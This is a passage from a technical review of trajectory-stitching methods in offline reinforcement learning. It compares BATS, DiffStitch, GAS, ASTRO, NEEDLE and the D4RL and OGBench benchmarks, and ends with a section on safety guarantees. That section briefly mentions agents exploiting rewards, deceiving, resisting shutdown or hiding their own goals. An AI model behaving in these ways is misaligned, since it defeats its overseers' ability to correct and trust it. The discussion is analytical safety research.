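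It is doubtful how much of this comes from joining fragments. The average without the three expert logs is 69.8, whereas Omori and colleagues scored 78.2 on nine logs of the same kinds of robot by cloning only the top 10% of trajectories. The comparison is rough because plain behavior cloning scored differently in the two papers, but selecting those trajectories requires no models.

### Planned links and exact values

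*BATS* (Char, Mehta et al., 2022) keeps the recorded trajectories and adds links between them. It starts with a table of the recorded states, in which the agent can take only the recorded actions. It then picks pairs of states and uses a learned dynamics model to plan a short sequence of actions from one to the other. If the planned endpoint is within a tolerance δ of the target, BATS adds the link to the table, along with any intermediate states the model predicted. It considers a link only if the target has a higher value than the state the current best policy would reach in the same number of steps.

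Because the table is finite, BATS can compute its values exactly with repeated Bellman optimality backups and doesn't need a network to estimate them. Each link carries a reward penalty c · d, where d is the distance by which the plan misses its target and c is a constant. BATS then trains the final policy to imitate routes that the best policy takes through the table.

For one-action links in a deterministic environment, Char and colleagues prove that the penalty can bound the true value. Suppose a link joins the two sides of the junction, and the vehicle's actual landing point differs in value from the intended one by at most 1.5. Subtracting 1.5 from the link's reward gives a lower bound of 8.5 for the route from A to G, and adding 1.5 gives an upper bound of 11.5. The stitched route is therefore certain to be better than a recorded direct trip worth 8, which has no uncertain links. The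 proof needs an accurate dynamics model for short stretches and a *bisimulation* distance, which measures how much two states differ in future rewards. Ordinary distance is unsuitable because two states can be close together but separated by a wall.

Char and colleagues managed to learn a bisimulation distance only for mountain car, a small problem where an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. The log contained mostly random actions and five expert trajectories. Plain cloning failed, but cloning after BATS reached a return of 95, above the 90 that counts as solving the task. When they replayed the actions of one stitched trajectory, the car closely followed the intended path in the real environment but strayed far from it within 100 steps in the learned dynamics model. A long stitched trajectory can therefore be reliable even when the model is not, as long as most of its steps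 come from the log.

In three D4RL mazes where a point moves around a plane, BATS scored 141.8, 133.6 and 107.7 from the smallest to the largest, against 3.8, 30.3 and 5.0 for cloning. These scores overstate its advantage in finding routes. Most of the other methods also found the goal but then left it, because the logs came from a controller that kept moving and rarely stopped there. BATS could plan actions that kept the point at the goal. COMBO, which combines CQL with short simulated runs, beat BATS in the largest maze with 150.3. Char and colleagues say that stitching is hard in higher-dimensional tasks, and leave random environments to future work.

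### Generating whole segments

The two methods so far need states that are already close together. *DiffStitch* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2024) is designed to connect trajectories that are far apart. It picks a low-return and a high-return trajectory at random and generates a path from the end of the first to the start of the second.

DiffStitch first estimates how many steps the bridge needs. It uses a diffusion model to generate a continuation from the last state of the first trajectory, and counts the steps until this continuation comes closest to the target state. The diffusion model then fills in that many states between the two endpoints. Separate networks generate the actions and rewards, so all the data on the bridge is synthetic. A dynamics model predicts the state that each generated action leads to, and DiffStitch discards the bridge if any prediction is too far from the corresponding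 generated state.

For the trips A, B, C and D, B, G, this would produce a drive from C to D, followed by the recorded trip to G. The total is again 10, plus the reward the network assigns to the new drive. But the method doesn't use the crossing at B and relies on a road that nobody has used. The dynamics model wasn't trained on that road, so it could easily accept an impossible drive. The new trajectory becomes ordinary training data for any offline RL method, and a value-based learner would then pass the 6 at G back to C.

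Diffusion composition, from a 2025 paper by Luo and colleagues, also uses generated trajectories to join fragments, but it leaves the logged data unchanged. In *NEEDLEWORK*, Ren, Hou and Song (2026) list it among the planners that construct trajectories while the policy is running. A false join would then affect the current plan instead of the training data. However, planning during use takes time. Hepburn and Montana say that Diffuser, an earlier diffusion planner, generates individual plans too slowly for many real applications.

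### Measuring distance in steps

Several recent methods replace ordinary distance with *temporal distance*, the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. A network ψ maps each state to a point in an abstract space, and training adjusts these points until

‖ψ(s) − ψ(g)‖ ≈ the number of steps from s to g.

Training uses IQL's expectile loss with a reward of −1 per step, so the estimate can combine pieces of different trajectories. Two points on opposite sides of a wall should be far apart. But the formula gives the same distance in both directions, so it can't represent a one-way street. The example log contains drives from B to G but none back, and the formula would still put B one step away when starting from G.

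*Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* builds a graph based on temporal distance, the number of steps between states. Its method, GAS, first drops states from which the recorded agent took a roundabout route, which at a strict setting leaves 2 to 8% of them. It then groups the remaining states into clusters and connects any two whose centers are close enough in steps, without generating new training data. At test time, a shortest-path algorithm finds a path through the graph to the goal, and a separate policy, trained on the recorded actions, moves toward each cluster on the path in turn.

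In the giant maze of OGBench, a newer benchmark of simulated robots, GAS scored 88.3 when trained on a log of short fragments. The best earlier method in the comparison, which learns to propose intermediate goals instead of looking them up in a graph, scored 1.0. GAS scored 75.3 without the filter and 55.8 with camera images as input. Doubling the distance between clusters lowered its score from 88.3 to 68.5. GAS doesn't test whether the robot can follow a connection. If a connection ran through a barrier, the robot would probably keep heading for the far side, because GAS doesn't update the graph when an attempt fails.

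*ASTRO* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2025) uses temporal distance to choose where generated segments should lead. It looks for a recorded state about M steps from the end of a fragment and discards combinations whose temporal distances don't match the number of steps between their states. A diffusion model then proposes actions for the gap, and a dynamics model predicts the states that would follow. The diffusion model uses the difference between the predicted and intended states to correct the actions as it refines them. The final segment contains the predicted states, even if they miss the target slightly, so its states and actions are consistent according to the dynamics model.

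Unlike the methods that restrict a learner to recorded actions, ASTRO leaves the behavior policy's support on purpose. Yu and colleagues criticize earlier augmentation methods for staying within it, and write that effective stitching "requires breaking through the constraints of behavior policies". The targets are still recorded states, so the novelty lies in the connecting actions and the states they pass through. (A later section takes up what this means for safety.)

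They trained two offline RL methods on each augmented log: IQL, and flow Q-learning (FQL), which can represent more complicated distributions over actions. The scores are averages for each group of tasks:

| Tasks | Learner | Original log | With DiffStitch | With ASTRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five OGBench locomotion tasks | IQL | 12.4 | 13.9 | 22.1 |
| Five OGBench locomotion tasks | FQL | 15.4 | 18.1 | 30.1 |
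| Three OGBench manipulation tasks | IQL | 38.5 | 37.9 | 44.1 |
| Three OGBench manipulation tasks | FQL | 72.9 | 73.7 | 78.4 |
| Six D4RL mazes | IQL | 57.3 | 65.3 | 70.4 |
| Six D4RL mazes | FQL | 78.2 | 85.0 | 88.6 |

ASTRO never lowered a score on the individual OGBench tasks, while DiffStitch did so in five of sixteen cases, mostly by a few points. The giant maze remained hard even with ASTRO: IQL scored 0 and FQL scored 10.4. GAS's score of 88.3 comes from a version of the task with several goals, so it isn't directly comparable to these scores.

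Yu and colleagues also replaced parts of ASTRO to test their effect. On four locomotion tasks, FQL averaged 18.6 with the original log and 36.8 with ASTRO. Choosing targets by ordinary distance gave 25.9, only slightly better than the 24.6 from choosing them at random. Even random targets improved on the original log, which suggests that some of the gain comes from more varied data. Generating the states first and then inferring the actions, much as DiffStitch does, gave 22.2, and on one humanoid task it reduced the score from 17.5 to 11.5. This variant also violated the environment's dynamics most often, at a rate of 17.4% in the large ant maze, compared with 5.3% for ASTRO.

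### Verified joins in robot data

Most of these methods assume a compact state description, such as positions and joint angles. Ren and colleagues work with camera images from real robots, where a generated state would have to be a realistic image. Their method, NEEDLE, avoids this by generating only actions, and each bridge between recorded observations is at most 23 steps long.

A bridge can skip a detour within a successful demonstration, lead from one successful demonstration to another, or lead from a failed attempt to a successful one. A bridge between successful demonstrations has to save time. For example, if the original demonstration has 100 steps left and the target has 40 left, a ten-step bridge saves 50 steps. This criterion replaces the value function used in the other methods and requires only the lengths of the demonstrations and whether they succeeded.

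For each pair of observations, a diffusion model proposes eight action sequences. A second network, the verifier, estimates whether each sequence reaches the target and in how many steps. Ren and colleagues train the verifier on short recorded segments, which can come from failed attempts because their actions still reached a later observation. For counterexamples, they pair the same actions with an observation that is too far ahead or from another trajectory. NEEDLE keeps at most one accepted bridge from each starting point, the one with the shortest remaining route.

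On a real two-armed robot, NEEDLE beat the strongest alternative by 24 percentage points at folding sweaters and by 18 at placing dishes in a rack, with 50 trials per task. On three simulated tasks with imperfect demonstrations, it beat plain cloning with a diffusion model by 8.4 points on average. Near-optimal demonstrations left less room for improvement, and NEEDLE's gain over the same baseline ranged from 0 to 4 points.

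In simulation, Ren and colleagues could replay the bridges and measure where they ended. On the three tasks, about 61%, 76% and 78% of the bridges the verifier accepted brought both the arm and the object within 5 centimeters of the target. Despite its errors, the verifier helped considerably on the hardest task, in which two arms transport an object. Training on the same number of unverified bridges reduced success there from 53.2% to 20.4%.

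NEEDLE also limits the damage from inexact bridges. It keeps the original actions in the training data, including those a bridge bypasses, so the policy still has examples to follow if it ends up on the old route. Each training example stops where the bridge ends, because the target's next actions may be wrong for a robot that landed slightly to one side. Adding those actions reduced success on the transport task to 45.6%. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that short bridges may not be enough for joins that involve prolonged contact or require the robot to react along the way.

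### When a join is false

A check with a low error rate can still approve many false joins, because these methods search through many candidates. Suppose 2% of the proposed joins would work, and the check accepts all of them plus 1% of the rest. Out of 1,000 proposals, it accepts 20 good joins and about 10 false ones, so about a third of the added joins are false. This may partly explain why so many of NEEDLE's bridges missed, although Ren and colleagues initially set the verifier's thresholds for a false-positive rate of 1%.

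A behavior-cloned policy copies a false join about as often as it appears in the data, but a value-based learner can do worse by preferring it to a real route. Suppose a barrier divides the junction, but the augmented log contains a join across it that makes driving from A to B appear to be worth 10. The learner then gives up a direct trip worth 8, and earns 4 if the vehicle can only continue to C.

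The usual safeguards of offline RL, such as CQL and IQL, offer little help with this because they guard against actions missing from the log. The invented action is now in the log, so both methods treat it as recorded experience. Marking and penalizing the invented transitions, as BATS does, is a partial remedy. In this case, a penalty above 2 would make the direct trip preferable again. But BATS bases its penalty on how far from the target the dynamics model predicts the planned link will end. If the model has no information about the barrier, it predicts that the link will end almost exactly at the target, and the penalty is close to zero.

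## Tests of the ability to join fragments

A test of stitching needs a log that contains every piece of a solution but no complete solution. The original hundred trips meet this condition for the route from A to G. A single recorded trip along A, B, G would spoil the test, because a learner could pick out that trip and copy it. Every test run also has to start at A, because a vehicle starting at D can reach G by repeating a recorded trip. Including runs from D would raise the score of a learner that can't join fragments.

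### D4RL's mazes and kitchen

D4RL only partly meets the condition that no logged run connects the test's start and goal. In its simplest navigation tasks, a planner steered a ball through a maze to one random goal after another for one to four million steps. The learned policy then has to find the shortest route to a fixed goal. AntMaze replaces the ball with a four-legged robot and gives a reward only at the goal. Fu and colleagues recorded the "diverse" logs by sending the robot from random starts to random goals, and the "play" logs by sending it between hand-picked places that don't necessarily include the test goal. Neither procedure excludes runs that connect the test's start and goal, and Ghugare and colleagues later found that most of the tested start-goal pairs occur together in the logs.

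The kitchen tasks allow more careful control of what the log contains. A robot arm must put several objects, such as a microwave, a kettle and a cabinet door, into a required arrangement. In the "complete" log, people perform all the steps in order. The "partial" log mixes in unrelated activity but still contains some full solutions, so a learner can succeed by imitating the right runs. Only the "mixed" log has no full solution. Fu and colleagues expected a policy trained on it to need generalization as well as stitching, because the arm moves through so many positions that the policy will reach states missing from the log.

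D4RL scores all its tasks on one scale, calculated as 100 × (return − random return)/(expert return − random return). For AntMaze and the kitchen, an estimate of the highest possible return replaces the expert return. In 2020, most algorithms struggled even with the ball in the large maze. The logs are still in use. *Minari* (2026), a public collection of 338 datasets, includes 31 from D4RL and publishes the scripts that generated them, so anyone can produce a variant, such as a log without the complete routes.

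### OGBench's short trips

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) includes datasets built to test stitching. Its "stitch" datasets cover the same mazes as the standard "navigate" datasets, but each trajectory spans at most four maze cells. Reaching a test goal can require joining pieces of up to eight trajectories. Each maze has five start-goal pairs, and the score is the average success rate across them.

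Park and colleagues call this *goal stitching* and point out that it can be necessary even if every recorded trajectory is optimal. Even if every driver in the example took the best road to their destination, a vehicle going from A to G would still have to combine two of their trips.

They tested six methods, all of which receive the goal as an input. GCBC is behavioral cloning with goals. GCIVL and GCIQL are goal-conditioned relatives of IQL. QRL learns a distance between states that obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. CRL estimates which goals the recorded behavior tended to reach after each action and improves on that behavior once. HIQL learns values much as GCIVL does, but uses one policy to pick an intermediate goal and another to move toward it. With the four-legged robot, they succeeded this often (in percent):

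| Maze | Log | GCBC | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | navigate | 29 | 72 | 71 | 88 | 95 | 96 |
| Medium | stitch | 45 | 44 | 29 | 59 | 53 | 94 |
| Large | navigate | 24 | 16 | 34 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
| Large | stitch | 3 | 18 | 7 | 18 | 11 | 67 |
| Giant | navigate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 16 | 65 |
| Giant | stitch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Park and colleagues conclude that methods that repeat their backups join trajectories better than one-step methods such as CRL. The table supports this only weakly. HIQL's scores fall much less than CRL's on the short trips, but HIQL also has two levels of policy, which may explain the difference. GCIQL repeats its backups but scores below CRL in the large maze. The results for a simple moving point support the conclusion more clearly. In the large maze, CRL fell from 39% to 0% when short trips replaced long ones,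 while QRL fell only from 86% to 84% and GCIQL from 34% to 31%.

In the medium maze, cloning did better when trained on short trips, and its success rate with camera images rose from 11% to 67%. A clone's random switches between overlapping trajectories may be enough for short routes, but its score in the large maze suggests that random switching fails when a route needs many joins.

Joining different skills is even harder. In one task, the robot has to dribble a ball to a goal, but the log contains only walks without the ball and dribbling that starts with the ball close by. In an open arena, GCBC did best with this log, succeeding 24% of the time. HIQL succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 58% when the log included the whole activity.

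### Lucky routes

Another of OGBench's mazes tests whether a method can distinguish a reliably good route from one that was fast only by luck. It is the same size as the large maze, but entering a "black hole" sends the agent to one of three exits at random, and one exit is a dead end. Some recorded trajectories therefore contain very fast trips that no policy could repeat reliably. With the moving point, QRL's success rate fell from 86% in the ordinary large maze to 4% in this one. Park and colleagues attribute such failures to methods learning only the values of states, which can lead them to credit an action with its luckiest outcome. POR and VAST can make the same error.

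Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a graph. They train a network to predict the next five steps and use the states with the least predictable futures as landmarks. Before planning a route through a landmark, their method, BGP, checks every place that recorded trajectories reached from there. If one of them has no route to the goal, BGP heavily penalizes the connection or drops it. Bae and colleagues report the largest gains on long tasks with random outcomes. In the ordinary large maze with long trips, BGP scored 90%, about the same as HIQL. The rule is so cautious that BGP could reject every route to the goal if each carries a small risk of a dead end.

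### What remains unsolved

GAS appears to have the strongest result for the robot in the giant maze. Its scores below come from *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, and the scores for QHyer, which predicts the chance of reaching a goal, come from Lei and colleagues.

| Task | Best of the six OGBench methods | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Giant maze, short trips | 2 | 88.3 (GAS) |
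| The same, from camera images | 0 | 55.8 (GAS) |
| Large maze, random movement | 10 | 94.2 (GAS) |
| The same, from camera images | 0 | 15.1 (GAS) |
| Household objects with locks | 51 | 73.6 (GAS) |
| Rearranging three cubes | 4 | 10 (QHyer) |
| Rearranging four cubes | 0 | 2 (QHyer) |

The third row uses logs in which the robot changed direction at random every ten steps. GAS's high score there shows that a log without purposeful behavior can be enough if it covers the maze well.

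A more complicated body makes the mazes much harder. After learning from short trips, HIQL guided a simulated humanoid through the medium maze 88% of the time, the large maze 28% of the time, and the giant maze 3% of the time. When the humanoid had to rely on camera images, none of the six methods succeeded more than 1% of the time in any maze, even with long trips in the log. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in the giant mazes with short trips, the best of six methods reached one of the humanoid's goals 11% of the time, and all six failed every time on two of the moving point's goals. A point is very easy to control, so the methods probably failed there because they didn't find the route.

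Part of the difficulty with images is deciding which views show nearby places. *MSPR* (2026) trains a network to produce state representations that predict the future at several time scales. With images and short trips, it succeeded 83% of the time in the medium maze, compared with 37% for an earlier way of representing goals. In the large maze, it succeeded 15% of the time, while GAS scored 75.2.

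### Exact joins and generalization

Trajectories in these mazes rarely pass through exactly the same state, so an agent that succeeds may have joined trajectories at a shared state, or its network may have treated similar states alike. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) separates these two explanations in a small world where the researchers could check whether states repeat.

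An agent moves around a square grid, where it can pick up boxes and put them down. Its goal is a picture of the grid with the boxes in their required places. There are no walls, and the agent can undo any move. Bortkiewicz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of stitching:

- **Exact stitching.** Training includes runs from the start to some waypoint and runs from that same waypoint to the goal, but none from the start to the goal.
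- **Generalized stitching.** Training includes runs that leave the start and runs that reach the goal, but they have no waypoint in common.

The route from A through B to G requires exact stitching, but it requires generalized stitching if vehicles from A pass only B₁ and vehicles from D pass only B₂.

Some researchers call a test *closed* if the agent can solve it without leaving the states seen in training, and *open* if a good solution will probably pass through new ones. A failure on an open test is harder to interpret, because the agent may have joined the fragments correctly and then failed to recognize a new state.

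Quarters, a test of exact stitching, starts all the boxes in one quarter of a six-by-six grid. During training, the agent moves them to a neighboring quarter. During testing, it has to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it can do with two consecutive moves between neighboring quarters, both familiar from training.

The experiments compared two ways of learning values. Temporal difference (TD) methods use backups. Monte Carlo methods learn from what actually followed in the same run, so in the running example they would value driving from A to B at 4. With one box, a deep Q-network (DQN), which is a TD method, was close to perfect in both training and testing. The two Monte Carlo methods, CRL and C-learning, did much worse in testing than in training. DQN's test performance fell as the number of boxes grew, and with four boxes it was 0%.

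Training covers a smaller share of the possible arrangements as the number of boxes grows, which helps explain the decline. If the boxes never leave the two quarters involved in a training task, training covers all 36 positions of a single box, but only about 74% of the arrangements of two boxes, 41% for three and 20% for four (11,736 out of 58,905). In the test, an agent that carries one box to the diagonal quarter while others remain behind creates an arrangement outside this set. Bortkiewicz and colleagues saw failures of this kind when they watched the runs. The agent could have avoided them by first moving all the boxes to the neighboring quarter, but its training did not reward it for keeping to familiar arrangements.

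The test of generalized stitching, called Few-to-Many, is closed. In one version with three boxes, one box is already in place at the start of every training task, but all three are out of place in the test. The agent has seen every arrangement of boxes and every goal in training, but never in these pairings. CRL, DQN with backups, and C-learning with and without backups all did almost as well on the test as in training. The Monte Carlo version of DQN did poorly, probably because it explored too little. Still, the results for CRL and C-learning show that Monte Carlo methods can solve new combinations without backups, presumably because the network represents similar situations in similar ways.

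This test is easier than it sounds. Once the agent has put one box in place, the rest is the same kind of task it was trained on. The agent needs to generalize only for the first delivery, and carrying a box to a free target looks much the same whether two or three boxes are out of place.

Larger networks narrowed the gap between training and testing for both TD and Monte Carlo methods. Bortkiewicz and colleagues enlarged the value network from two layers of 256 units to eight layers of 1,024, and found that size mattered more than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo. They varied the size only in Few-to-Many, so their experiments don't show whether a larger network would have let DQN succeed in Quarters with four boxes. Ghugare and colleagues saw hardly any benefit from adding layers to Decision Transformer in their maze tests. The two results are compatible because one concerns value networks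 and the other imitation. A network that enforces the triangle inequality made CRL worse, perhaps because every path in the grid is equally long in both directions.

All these agents trained online, each collecting 500 million steps of its own experience, so the experiments don't test for the hidden errors of offline learning. Online training particularly helps Monte Carlo methods, which learn the value of the behavior that produced the data, because that behavior keeps improving online but is fixed in a log. CRL's fall from 83% to 11% in OGBench's large maze, where it learned from a fixed log, fits this explanation. Bortkiewicz and colleagues chose the tasks that the agents practiced but not the paths they took, so an exploring agent may sometimes have carried a box into the diagonal quarter during training. A fixed log could have excluded such paths.

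### Good values, poor policies

The agents in the box experiments picked actions directly from their Q-values. A robot with continuous motor commands usually needs a separate policy network, which can fail even if the values are right. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024), Park, Frans and colleagues asked whether offline learners are held back by inaccurate values, by a poor method of turning values into a policy, or by a policy that fails in states it didn't see in training.

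To separate the first two, they varied the amount of data for the values and for the policy independently, in 15,488 training runs across eight environments. They combined different ways of learning values with three ways of obtaining a policy:

- weighted cloning, as in IQL
- direct maximization of the Q-value with a cloning term, as in TD3+BC
- sampling several actions from a clone and taking the one with the highest Q-value, much as BCQ does

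On a simulated walking robot with ten million steps of exploratory data, IQL's values gave a return of 191 with weighted cloning and 425 with direct maximization. The behavior policy's values gave 146 and 351, respectively. Switching from weighted cloning to direct maximization therefore more than doubled the return, while switching from the behavior policy's values to IQL's added only 20 to 30%. Weighted cloning can only redistribute probability among recorded actions, so it leaves much of the information in the values unused.

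In D4RL's large AntMaze, however, learning the right values was decisive. Values of the behavior policy led to a score of 0 with all three kinds of policy and every amount of data, while IQL's values led to scores between 38 and 45 with a million steps of data. This agrees with the failure of one-step RL in the earlier AntMaze results. The ranking was different in a version of the maze with goals as inputs. With direct maximization and ten million steps, CRL's values of the behavior policy led to a score of 89, compared with 59 for IQL's values. Values of the behavior policy may be good enough if the log already contains routes between most of the tested places, as Ghugare and colleagues found for D4RL.

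Park and colleagues' other main finding is that policies often choose well in states like those in the log but lose most of their performance in the unfamiliar states they reach when they run. Stitching can easily lead to such states, since a vehicle that leaves one recorded route for another may travel between them for a while. More varied data helped, even when the recorded behavior was worse. So did adjusting the policy while it ran, using the value network to improve its actions in the states it met.

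Later work supports parts of this diagnosis. GAS trains its low-level policy by direct maximization and cites the study for that choice. Huang and colleagues found that values were accurate near the data but the policy was too restricted to use them. But in Park and colleagues' 2025 experiments on very long tasks, errors in long chains of backups remained a serious problem even after they removed most other obstacles. On tasks of moderate length, the policy is often easier to improve than the values, but errors in the values can still limit performance on very long tasks.

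### Robot arms

High scores on robot-arm tasks often have explanations other than stitching. GAS scored 87.3 on the partial kitchen dataset, compared with 69.5 for goal-conditioned behavioral cloning. That dataset contains complete solutions, so GAS could have scored higher by finding and following them more reliably.

The data for OGBench's arm tasks doesn't include complete solutions in this way. For the cube tasks, a scripted arm repeatedly moved random cubes to random places. The test requires a particular arrangement, which may involve stacking cubes or swapping their positions. QHyer succeeded 84% of the time with one cube, 56% with two, 10% with three and 2% with four. Each added cube multiplies the possible arrangements, so fewer trajectories share a state.

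A puzzle task shows the same change more precisely. The arm presses buttons that switch their own color and that of their neighbors until the whole board matches a target. GCIQL solved 95% of the tests on a nine-button board with 512 color patterns, and 12% on a 24-button board with almost 17 million. A log can cover the small board well enough for exact joins. On the large board, the learner needs ordinary generalization to work out what a button does in patterns it has never seen.

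Another OGBench task involves a cube, a window, a drawer and buttons that lock or unlock the window and drawer. The longest test requires eight actions in the right order, such as unlocking the drawer before opening it. Zheng and colleagues trained nine methods, including VAST, separately on each of the task's five goals. No method succeeded more than 9% of the time on the fourth goal or 1% on the fifth. GAS did much better on these two goals. It averaged 73.6% over all five, so it must have averaged at least about 34% on these two, even if it scored perfectly on the other three. The training setups differ, but searching a graph for a sequence of intermediate goals evidently helps when the order of actions matters.

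On real robots, the best evidence that added connections help comes from NEEDLE. Ren and colleagues compared it with other methods, including some that select or reweight recorded behavior, and gave every method the same image encoder and policy architecture. On the real robot, the other policies mostly failed by looping through an inefficient motion from the demonstrations. NEEDLE's large lead is therefore hard to explain by selection or reweighting alone. Unverified connections hurt performance, which suggests that it matters where the connections lead. But some of NEEDLE's connections are shortcuts within a single demonstration, and all of them add new actions, so the overall success rates don't show how much of the gain came from joining different demonstrations.

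### Dialogue and language agents

Fu and colleagues list dialogue systems among the early successes of offline RL, but they left dialogue out of D4RL because judging a conversation takes expensive human labeling. Web navigation is easier to score, since a program can often check whether a task is finished. Minari includes four text logs of people navigating websites.

In such logs, unlike in mazes, the state may be the whole conversation so far. Two conversations then almost never share a state after the first few messages, and exact joins are impossible for the reason given in the first section. A language model could still connect them by treating similar conversations alike, which would be generalized stitching in Bortkiewicz and colleagues' sense. A higher average reward after training on a log wouldn't show that the model had done this, because imitating the best conversations could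 also raise the reward.

A proper test would resemble the "mixed" kitchen log. Some recorded sessions might end once the person has found a product, while others begin with a full shopping cart and end with a payment. An agent trained on both would have to complete a whole purchase. It should be compared with filtered cloning and with the same language model without the training, since that model may already be able to complete a purchase.

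## What staying within the data guarantees

When a policy stays within the data, each individual step it takes already appears in the log. If the people or programs that produced the log behaved acceptably, it seems to follow that the policy will too. Several researchers have defended versions of this idea. Sam Marks's 2022 essay *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* applies it to agents that imitate people. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) makes the strongest claim, calling offline RL "intrinsically safe" when the data are safe. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses closeness to an acceptable policy to protect against a badly chosen reward.

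### The argument from imitation

Marks compares two kinds of agents to two ways of making a picture of a cat. Adjusting an image until a classifier is as confident as possible that it shows a cat produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. A generative model, which learns to produce new examples resembling its training data, draws a normal cat. Marks expects a similar difference between agents. One that maximizes a score may bring about a bizarre situation that happens to score well, while one that predicts what a high-scoring human would do next should stay close to ordinary human behavior. His main example of the second kind is Decision Transformer.

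An agent that stays within the data doesn't have to explore while it is still incompetent. It can also pick up values that nobody wrote into the reward. If the demonstrators never knocked over a vase, the agent probably won't either, even if the reward doesn't penalize it. The agent should show fewer novel behaviors of any kind, including exploits of the reward, deception and resistance to being switched off. But it can't do much better than the best humans.

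Stitching changes this argument because it is meant to do better than any recorded run. The point about vases mostly still holds, since knocking one over takes a single step and every step in a stitched route was recorded, but the point about novelty holds less well because the route as a whole is new.

Marks describes his reasoning as somewhere between a sketch of an argument and an attempt to justify an intuition, and he lists several weaknesses. Unfamiliar inputs may produce unfamiliar behavior. A model that imitates people by planning three steps ahead might act strangely if it began to plan four. Harmful behavior may be statistically close to good behavior, so a small departure from the data could lead to it. Imitation also does not rule out a model that has acquired its own goals and hides them. If the agent keeps learning from its own runs, an exploit can gradually become part of the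 data it imitates. Marks suggests keeping a fixed share of human examples in that data, such as half, as one remedy.

In the comments on the essay, one reader objected that if an agent drifts closer to a vase than any demonstrator went, it has no example of what to do there. Another pointed out that actions that each look human can add up to a plan no human would follow (discussed in the next section). How much these objections matter depends on what "close to the data" means, because its possible meanings give quite different guarantees.

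### Harms that never occur in the log

Let h(s, a) be the harm from taking action a in state s, and suppose it is 0 at every pair in the support. If the policy's occupancy d is 0 everywhere else, its expected harm is

Σ d(s, a) h(s, a) = 0,

because in every term either d or h is 0. A vehicle that keeps to the four recorded roads never drives into the river, whatever order it takes them in. This holds for any reward, including a badly wrong one, and for any amount of stitching.

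The guarantee covers only harms that depend on the current action and the information in the current state description. It also applies to the distribution from which the log was sampled, so a possible harm may not appear in the log. If one drive in a thousand from B to G ends in a crash, a log of fifty such drives will contain no crash about 95% of the time. A policy that takes this drive stays within the data but could still crash.

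Artificial connections, such as those ASTRO adds, weaken the guarantee further. A policy that stays within the augmented log may take steps that no one has tried, and the safety of those steps depends on the accuracy of the dynamics model used to approve them.

### How supported actions lead out of the support

Choosing a recorded action at every step doesn't always keep a policy within the support. Suppose a few vehicles took the third road from B, and a supervisor stopped each of them at the riverbank. The log now includes the harmless drive from B to the bank, but no action at the bank, because every trip that reached it ended there. A clone will take this road as often as the recorded drivers did, and will then have to choose an action at the bank without any data on what to do there.

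Li and colleagues identify truncated trajectories as a general cause of this problem. Truncation happens when someone stops a run early or intervenes for safety, so the log tends to lack data exactly where the danger begins. Cloning stays within the support of the data only under stronger conditions, such as a log of complete trajectories.

A pessimistic learner can avoid the trap because it assigns a low value to every unrecorded action at the bank, where the data run out. The backups that join fragments also carry this low value back to the road leading there. If the bank is worth −20, so is the drive to it, and the policy turns toward G. Li and colleagues call the resulting tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct".

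### Harms that occur rarely

The support guarantee says nothing about a harm that the log contains even once. If one recorded driver in a thousand took a dangerous road, the policy may take it on every trip without leaving the support. Limiting the density ratio C limits this too. For any cost c(s, a) that is never negative,

Σ d(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ Σ C μ(s, a) c(s, a)

= C Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a).

The inequality holds because C is the largest value of d/μ, so d is at most Cμ at every pair. The policy's expected cost per step is therefore at most C times the log's, and it is 0 if the log's cost is 0.

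In the example, suppose each drive from B to G does one unit of damage and the other roads do none. A quarter of the log's steps are drives from B to G, so the log averages 1/4 unit of damage per step. A vehicle that always takes the route A, B, G spends half its steps on that road, so it averages 1/2. The ratio is exactly C = 2, so the bound can't be tightened in general. If the damage happened on the road to C instead, this vehicle would do none.

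The bound fails if benefits can offset harms. If each drive to G counts as +1 and each drive to C as −1, the log's average is 0. The bound is twice that, which is also 0, but the policy's average is 1/2.

A factor of 2 is reassuring if the log's rate of harm is low. But C grows when the policy relies on rare fragments, as stitching often does. If only one vehicle in a hundred turned from B to G, a policy that always does so has C = 100, and an accident that occurred on one trip in 10,000 could then occur on one in 100. Long routes can raise C further. If a route passes ten junctions and half the remaining recorded vehicles leave it at each one, only one trip in 1,024 makes the tenth correct turn. The policy makes that turn on every trip, so any harm there becomes 1,024 times as common per trip.

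Most offline methods limit how far the policy's action probabilities depart from the behavior policy's in each state, which is a much weaker restriction than limiting occupancy directly. If the policy can make each action at most κ times as likely as the behavior policy does, its occupancy of a state after H steps can be up to κᴴ times the behavior policy's. With κ = 1.1 and H = 100, that factor is about 13,800.

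### Safe policy improvement

The phrase "safe policy improvement" suggests a limit on harm, but it refers to a limit on lost return. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, look for a policy π that satisfies

J(π) ≥ J(πᵦ) − ζ

with probability at least 1 − δ, where ζ is the shortfall they are willing to accept. With enough data, a learner can simply fit a model to the log and find the best policy in it. A sufficient number of records for every state-action pair is

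N = 8V²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) · log(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ),

where V is the largest possible return and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For a grid of 25 squares with four moves, γ = 0.95, 95% confidence and an accepted shortfall of V/10, this comes to about 8.2 million records per pair.

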